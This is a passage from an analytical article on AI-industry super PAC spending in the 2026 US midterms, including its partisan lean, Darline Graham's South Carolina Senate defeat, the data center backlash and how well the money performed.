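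The tallies also leave out direct contributions to campaigns from companies' own PACs. The PACs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic gave $2.4 million, according to PaidForPolitics, which doesn't break the total down by party. Even if all of it had gone to one party, the Republican share would be between 58% and 65%. These companies also disagree about AI rules, so not all of this money counts as pro-AI.

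#### Payments through Delaware companies

The watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May against the super PACs American Mission and Think Big, alleging that they used shell companies to hide who was really doing the work they paid for (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Each group had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in all, to two companies registered in Delaware, according to the complaint covered in Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both were registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their official addresses.

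The public can learn little from a notice that lists a single payee. American Mission's notice of 26 July reports $276,803 for "media placement" in support of Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican. The only firm listed is Summit Ridge Media Group, at a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The notice doesn't show which stations ran the ads or who made them.

This shouldn't affect the party split, because the notices still give the candidate and the amount. It matters more for the rules on coordination, because outsiders can't check whether a super PAC and a candidate share a vendor if they don't know who the vendors are. The complaint is an allegation, not an FEC finding.

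#### State races

None of these counts include money for state candidates. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that AI groups' state spending had gone mostly to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Republicans controlled the legislatures in all of these except California and Illinois, so a group that wanted to influence state lawmakers had more reason to support Republicans.

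The only clear sum from Leading the Future is its $3 million gift to American Mission Florida. If all of that supported Republicans, adding it would raise their share from 62% to just over 65%.

Meta's money is harder to assign to a party. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta backed three super PACs: American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. They are separate from Leading the Future, and their spending could move the partisan split in either direction.

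#### Gifts to Trump and the parties

Including gifts that never paid for an AI super PAC's ads would shift the Republican lean the most. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* counts $42 million from the AI industry to Donald Trump, more than Leading the Future's network spent on all its candidates for Congress.

Republican Party committees and the main super PACs for Republicans in Congress took in about another $13.3 million, compared with about $3.6 million for their Democratic equivalents. Republicans therefore got 79% of the party money, even before counting Trump's share. Adding all of these gifts to the support spending would raise the overall Republican share to about 83%.

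That number measures something different from Newsweek's. The tracker defines the AI industry broadly, including companies such as the defense firm Anduril, and donors can have many reasons to give to a president. Most of the money also didn't go to candidates for Congress. Still, the number is a good reason not to treat an even split in super PAC ads as proof that the industry's money is neutral.

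### Leading the Future's case that it is bipartisan

Leading the Future gave each of its two arms $20 million, and contributions from other donors left their funding nearly equal. FEC figures for 2025 list $5.5 million for Think Big and $5.25 million for American Mission.

The Democratic arm, Think Big, also spent a larger share of its money than American Mission did, at least 90% compared with about 80%. Republicans still ended up with more support because Think Big put over 40% of its spending, $8.2 million, into attacking Bores, while American Mission attacked nobody. If Think Big had used that money to support other Democrats, the two parties would have had about equal support, even with Building the Future included.

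This is a strong point in the network's favor, but the network spent millions to make an example of a Democrat and nothing against any Republican. It could have attacked Republicans too, since members of both parties had opposed federal limits on state AI laws in 2025.

The network also endorsed Democrats in September, according to an Axios report that Sataua cites. Endorsements cost nothing, so spending is a better measure of the network's partisan lean. Think Big spent about $260,000 (CNBC put it at $310,000) to support Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman who needed help in a competitive Florida race. That is significant support, but only about a twentieth of what the network spent on Graham.

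Transformer and Citation Needed both treat Building the Future, which had no Democratic counterpart, as part of Leading the Future's network. By October, then, the equal funding of the two older arms no longer reflected the network as a whole.

### What the other explanations can account for

The $4.8 million spent for Graham is about two-thirds of the Republican lead of $7.3 million. The remaining $2.5 million is less than a third of what Think Big spent against Bores. A fairly ordinary difference in the available races could have produced that remainder.

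#### Open safe seats

The supply of open safe seats is one such difference. American Mission mostly supported newcomers running for seats that other Republicans were leaving. Think Big supported more incumbents, and incumbents in safe seats usually need less help.

The primary calendar affected the lean. According to Transformer's log, by the end of March American Mission had spent about $2.0 million on four Republicans in Texas, which had many open seats, and Think Big had spent $2.5 million on two Democrats in Illinois. The Texas Tribune (2026) described AI super PACs as supporting candidates from both parties, "though primarily Republicans".

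Democrats also have open safe seats, including the one Bores wanted, which weakens this explanation. A proper test would require counting the suitable openings in each party, and none of the trackers does that. The explanation does fit the many smaller sums spent for Republicans, which produced the lean outside Graham's race.

#### Data centers and Trump's AI agenda

The gap between the parties in Newsweek's data center scores very likely explains why Building the Future chose a Republican for its first race. But the group's money raises the Republican share only from 59% to 62%.

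American Mission's goal of a single national rulebook had support in both parties, but Trump's backing gave Republicans a reason to go along with it. Many of the candidates American Mission supported had Trump's endorsement, which also made them likely to win their primaries. It is therefore hard to tell whether American Mission chose them because they supported his agenda or because they were likely to win.

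#### Control of Congress

Republicans held both chambers of Congress and the White House throughout the campaign. To get a federal law passed soon, a company needs the support of the party that decides which bills get a vote. This explanation fits the gifts to Trump and the Republican committees well, including $3.9 million for a fund led by House Speaker Mike Johnson.

That explanation fits the super PAC ads less well. Most of American Mission's early candidates wouldn't take office until January 2027, when the majority might have changed. A group trying to please whoever held power next should have moved toward Democrats as the polls got worse for Republicans, but Leading the Future's network moved toward Republicans.

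#### The late defense of Graham

The network's spending leaned much more Republican after the early summer. Between the 9 July version of Citation Needed's figures and the final version, support for Republicans rose by $9.5 million and support for Democrats by $3.1 million. Republicans got about three-quarters of this new support, compared with 56% of the earlier money.

Half of the Republican increase was for Graham. Excluding her, Republicans got about 60% of the new support, or slightly over half if PaidForPolitics's total for Think Big is correct. Most of the change after July therefore came from her race.

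A shortage of money can't explain why the network spent so much more to support Graham than any Democrat. It had $34 million on hand and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to an analysis of FEC data cited by Sataua. It could have paid for a similar campaign for a Democrat in a close race.

Graham's race was unusual because she was already in the Senate, had said the country needed data centers, and was in unexpected trouble in a Republican state. The New York Times report quoted by Political Wire described her election as part of an effort by the data center industry to "assert its power". On that account, the groups were defending the right to build data centers as much as they were defending Graham, and they might have given similar help to a friendly Democrat in the same position, though there was no such Democrat in 2026.

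## November 2026: Graham's defeat and how the other backed candidates fared

Annie Andrews, a pediatrician, beat Darline Graham on 3 November by 1,044,001 votes to 952,191, or 51.1% to 46.6%. The State Election Commission met to certify the results eight days later, according to The Sumter Item's *State Election Commission certifies 2026 Statewide General Election* (2026). South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, and CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) called the result a stunning upset.

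### How far Graham ran behind other Republicans

Republicans did badly across the state, but most still won. They swept the statewide constitutional offices for the fifth election in a row, with much smaller majorities than usual, according to Charleston City Paper's *GOP holds onto S.C. constitutional offices, Wilson wins* (2026). The table compares Graham with other Republicans on the same ballot and with her brother in his last two general elections.

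| Race | Republican | Democrat | Republican margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate 2014 (Lindsey Graham) | 54.3% | 38.8% | +15.5 |
| Senate 2020 (Lindsey Graham) | 54.4% | 44.2% | +10.3 |
| Attorney general 2026 (David Stumbo) | 52.3% | 47.6% | +4.7 |
| Governor 2026 (Alan Wilson) | 51.6% | 47.1% | +4.5 |
| US House 2026, all seven districts | 50.7% | 48.1% | +2.6 |
| Senate 2026 (Darline Graham) | 46.6% | 51.1% | −4.5 |

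Darline Graham's margin was about 15 points worse than her brother Lindsey's in 2020. Wilson's margin was six points worse than Lindsey's, so, very roughly, the bad year for Republicans explains six of the 15 points. Something about the Senate race itself must explain the other nine, and an ordinary Republican would probably have held the seat.

Wilson got about 99,000 more votes than Graham, who lost by about 92,000. On net, nearly one in ten of Wilson's voters didn't vote for Graham. WSOC TV's *Split-ticket voting emerges as key factor in South Carolina’s historic Senate race* (2026) quotes one voter who chose both Wilson and Andrews and had never supported a Democrat for statewide office. The voter gave Graham's candidacy as the main reason. Wilson and Andrews both carried York County, Andrews by about 51% to 47%, according to WSOC TV's *York County voters react to Annie Andrews’ surprising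 Senate win* (2026).

Exit polls also showed that one in ten 2024 Trump voters chose Andrews, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Annie Andrews’ Path to Unlikely Red-State Senator* (2026). The Post gave much of the credit to her careful outreach to Republicans. She ran ahead of all seven Democratic candidates for the House, although the Senate Democrats' super PAC spent less on her than on any other competitive Senate candidate.

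High turnout also helped Andrews. More than 59% of registered voters cast a ballot, a record for a midterm (Schechter, Garcia and Morgan, *South Carolina voters flip Senate, congressional and SC House seats*, 2026). Will Folks credited her win to a surge in Black turnout and Republican dissatisfaction with Graham (*Annie Andrews' Upset Win*, FITSNews, 2026). Andrews got 15,260 more votes than Kamala Harris did in the state in 2024, when over half a million more people voted.

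### Why voters turned against Graham

A poll of 500 people on 27–29 October had Andrews ahead by five points, very close to the final margin. It also found that 58% viewed Graham unfavorably and 34% favorably (*South Carolina Statewide Topline Report*, 2026). More people, 46%, had a favorable view of Trump, who was the main reason she was running.

Her family name didn't help much either. Asked about her being Lindsey Graham's sister, 48% of voters polled said it made them think the state needed a new voice, and 20% said it made them think she would be the conservative senator the state needed. Trump's support made 45% more likely to vote for Andrews and 37% more likely to vote for Graham. These answers are weak evidence of what changed anyone's mind, because committed Democrats will say that almost anything about a Republican makes them more likely to vote for the Democrat. Graham's favorability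 is more useful evidence, because a Republican liked by only a third of voters is at risk of losing even in South Carolina.

The poll had no question about data centers, so it can't show how much they contributed to Graham's unpopularity. The local reporting shows that at least some people voted on the issue. Preston Stegall, a creative professional in Rock Hill, told WSOC-TV that he voted because of worries about AI and data centers. Andrews had called for a two-year moratorium on data center development and promised that "if a community says no, the answer is no."

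Some of the counties that moved to Andrews had been fighting over data centers. FITSNews names twelve counties that she won after Democrats had gone many years without winning them. At least three of the twelve, Chester, Clarendon and York, had passed moratoriums, which is about what chance would produce, since 13 of the state's 46 counties (28%) had them by October. Residents of Colleton had stopped a project through a lawsuit. Greenville and Florence also flipped, and the shift was large nearly everywhere. A fair test would compare the swing in all 13 counties with that in the other 33, after adjusting for race, income and how rural each county is.

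Graham would have needed to win over about 46,000 of Andrews's voters, a little over 2% of everyone who voted. Data centers could easily have swung that many votes, but so could Trump, her lack of experience or her opponent's campaign. Several of these may each have been enough to change such a close result, so it makes little sense to name one as the cause.

### The ballot measures and the national case

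The clearest evidence of opposition to data centers came from ballot measures. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures that night. These votes are better evidence than a poll because they have consequences, and better than a candidate's defeat because voters are judging data centers, not a party or a candidate.

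The 41 places probably weren't typical, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where people are already angry. A ballot measure also lets a loyal Republican vote against a data center and still vote for Republicans in every race. Opponents could therefore have won many of these measures even if the issue had little effect on who went to Congress.

A Wall Street Journal poll suggests a bigger effect, with 56% of voters calling data centers a key issue in deciding whom to support for Congress, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (2026). In September, only 16% of Americans had named AI as a policy priority. Some of the gap could reflect a real change in opinion during a campaign full of ads about data centers, but most of it is probably because people readily call an issue important when a pollster brings it up.

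The In These Times article is by two organizers at Make the Road Action, a group that campaigned on these issues. They argue that pro-data-center positions helped defeat two Pennsylvania Republicans, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan. More than 77% of the voters they canvassed in one part of the state were worried about the growth of data centers, but the terrible year for Republicans could also explain both defeats.

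Their example of Jimmy Gomez is more interesting because a swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California with a pro-tech reputation, lost to a progressive challenger in what Punchbowl News called an "AI proxy battle". But this is only one race, and an incumbent can lose to a challenger on the left for many reasons.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in TIME, concluded that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. That seems right, but nobody has shown how large the effect was. Democrats led or tied in many places where they usually lose, and voters had many other complaints, including the cost of living and the president.

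### Did the AI money cost Graham votes?

There is more reason to blame Graham's defeat on the data center issue than on the $4.8 million in pro-AI support. She had said on camera that she was "for data centers", so Andrews could have attacked her as "Data Center Darline" without any super PAC spending. The money let Andrews also attack her over who wanted her elected, but it paid for a lot of advertising in her favor. It would have lost her the seat only if the backlash outweighed the benefit of the ads by about 46,000 voters.

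Democrats also won the Senate races in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, all of which Trump had carried by more than ten points in 2024. AI groups spent little or nothing on those races. In her postelection account, White lists $81,000 in AI money for Roger Marshall in Kansas, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa and only crypto money for Ken Paxton in Texas. Since Republicans lost those states without millions from AI donors, Graham might have lost South Carolina without that money too.

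Some in the industry apparently still worried about a backlash. In These Times cites reporting that Leading the Future pulled back in the last weeks because it feared its support would hurt candidates. (The article isn't reliable on every detail, since it says that Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, who are donors, run the network.) If the network did fear this, it either made an exception for Graham or decided that she was already in enough trouble to justify the risk.

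Graham most likely lost because she was a weak candidate in a very bad year, with data centers hurting her somewhat and the pro-AI money making little difference either way.

### The other contested races

AI groups spent much less in other close races. The table combines figures from Sataua and White and includes some primary spending. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative AI group, is listed separately because most tallies of pro-AI money leave it out.

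| Race | Whom the money helped | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future's network** | | | |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 51.5% to 45.7% |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost, 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
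| **Alliance for a Better Future** | | | |
| Michigan, Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| **AI-safeguards groups** | | | |
| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
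| North Carolina 1st | Don Davis (D), by opposing Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D), by opposing Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The percentages for the House races come from early counts, but Flint and Buckhout both conceded. American Mission also spent $616,000 supporting Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona's 1st District. White still considered that race too close to call the morning after the election.

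Flint and Buckhout show the limits of the network's approach. American Mission spent on both in the primaries, and both won their nominations. Democrats then won the seat Flint was running for, although the nomination had looked like the harder contest. The network gained little or nothing from its spending on that race.

The table shows that AI groups helped ten Republicans, of whom only Ricketts won, and three Democrats, who all won. Party predicts these results much better than views on AI regulation do. The safeguards groups backed Marques and Singer, who both lost, while Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, who beat Singer in Florida.

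### Why party mattered more than message

Other big spenders show the same pattern on a much larger scale. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates the share of each group's outside spending in the general election that supported winners or opposed losers. The share was 3% of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and 4% for CLF, its House counterpart. It was 100% for WinSenate, which spends for Senate Democrats, and 91% for HMP, which spends for House Democrats.

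Single-issue groups that mostly favored Democrats did just as well. The gun-control group Everytown scored 100% and the environmental group LCV Victory Fund scored 97%. Government That Works PAC, which ran the ad accusing data centers of bankrolling Graham, scored 99%. These scores don't prove that guns decided all 11 of Everytown's races or that the ad worked.

In a year like this, a group's score depends mainly on how much of its money goes to Republicans and how much of that Republican money goes to close races. Suppose a group spends 62% of its money on Republicans and 38% on Democrats, as the pro-AI super PACs did with their support spending, and puts all of it into close races. If Democrats win every one of those races, the group scores 38%, however good its ads are.

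This argument is weaker if data centers helped cause the Democratic victory. Party would not then be a separate explanation, because some voters would have punished Republicans over data centers. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on ads attacking data centers, so they clearly thought the issue would help them. But Republicans lost too many races, with backing from too many kinds of spender, for data centers to explain most of the losses.

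More money didn't prevent Republican losses. Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms*, put total spending by Trump's super PAC at about $471 million, about 100 times what the pro-AI groups spent on Graham. New filings showed that the super PAC finished the year with almost nothing left after "landslide Republican losses", in the words of a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026).

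### How well the pro-AI money did

Depending on the measure, Leading the Future's network either did quite well in November or lost almost everything it tried to win.

| Measure | Whose money | On the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars in decided general election races | American Mission and Think Big | 69% of $6.8 million |
| The same, with Building the Future added | Leading the Future's network | About 50% of $9.3 million |
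| The same, without any money for Graham | Leading the Future's network | Between 82% and 100% |
| Candidates in the four decided close races | Leading the Future's network | 1 of 4 |
| Dollars in those four races, including primaries | Leading the Future's network | 4% of $6.2 million |
| Dollars in decided general election races | Public First network | 77% of $1.1 million |
| Decided competitive races | All crypto and AI super PACs | 3 of 12 |

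The 69% figure comes from PaidForPolitics. Adding the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent on Graham lowers it to about half, while leaving out all spending on Graham raises it to at least 82%. At least $1.1 million, and possibly nearly all, of the $2.1 million that American Mission and Think Big lost was spent on her.

The network spent roughly $4.7 million on candidates who won, most of it in safe seats. Only $260,000 was spent on Moskowitz, its one winner in the close races. Think Big's safe-seat Democrats, such as Ritchie Torres in the Bronx, were never in serious danger in a year like this. White calls this spending a "back the winners" strategy.

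The network's record would look best if measured by the share of its candidates who won. PaidForPolitics lists 50 candidates the network supported. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in a primary, and Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost in November. Even if a few more lost in other races, the network could probably advertise a win rate above 80%. That rate would give Graham's loss no more weight than the loss of a candidate who received a tenth as much money.

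The Public First network's 77% is also weak evidence for the opposite message. The network spent only $1.1 million in these races, and the $600,000 it spent against Evans probably accounts for most of that 77%. Its $857,000 for Singer must have gone mainly to his primary, because otherwise the figure couldn't have been close to 77%.

#### Separating AI money from crypto money

White's headline numbers look far worse for the tech industry, but they are mostly about crypto. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. (A chart in the same article gives a total of $92.4 million for competitive races, which would raise the losing share from 73% to 80%.)

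More than $64 million of the losses was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier, beat Jon Husted to return to the Senate. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That also matters for AI groups, because Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method and depends on the same fear.

About $7 million in AI money was on the losing side of White's nine races, less than a tenth of the $74.7 million total. More than half of it was spent for Graham, and nearly $1 million was the Public First network's support for Marques in Alabama. Citing the full total as a defeat for AI money therefore greatly overstates the loss.

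By PaidForPolitics' measure, Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's arm for Republican races, spent 22% of its $72.5 million backing winners. That is well below the 69% for Leading the Future's affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, but above the share for the Republican Party's own groups. The gap with Leading the Future is mostly because the crypto network spent heavily on a close race and the AI network mostly didn't.

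### Reactions and the money left over

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It had good reason to be pleased, since Leading the Future had spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race, and the new Democratic majorities in Congress would include more skeptics of data centers. But at least two Republicans backed by Public First had also lost. Leading the Future still had allies among the winners, including Democrats in the new majorities, and would need their support to get the single national rulebook it wants.

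In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. Alex Bores, the network's main target in the primaries, told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment before the election. White expected the industry to tell "a very different story" about its results afterward, presumably one based on win rates.

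Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan, down from the $34 million its network had reported in October. Stan also cites a WIRED estimate that it spent about $10 million on the general election. Even if it spent all of that after the October report, about $4 million of the drop would remain unexplained, unless the two cash figures cover different committees.

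Leading the Future's post-election report was due on 3 December. Unlike Trump's super PAC, the network had kept enough money for four more campaigns the size of the one for Graham.
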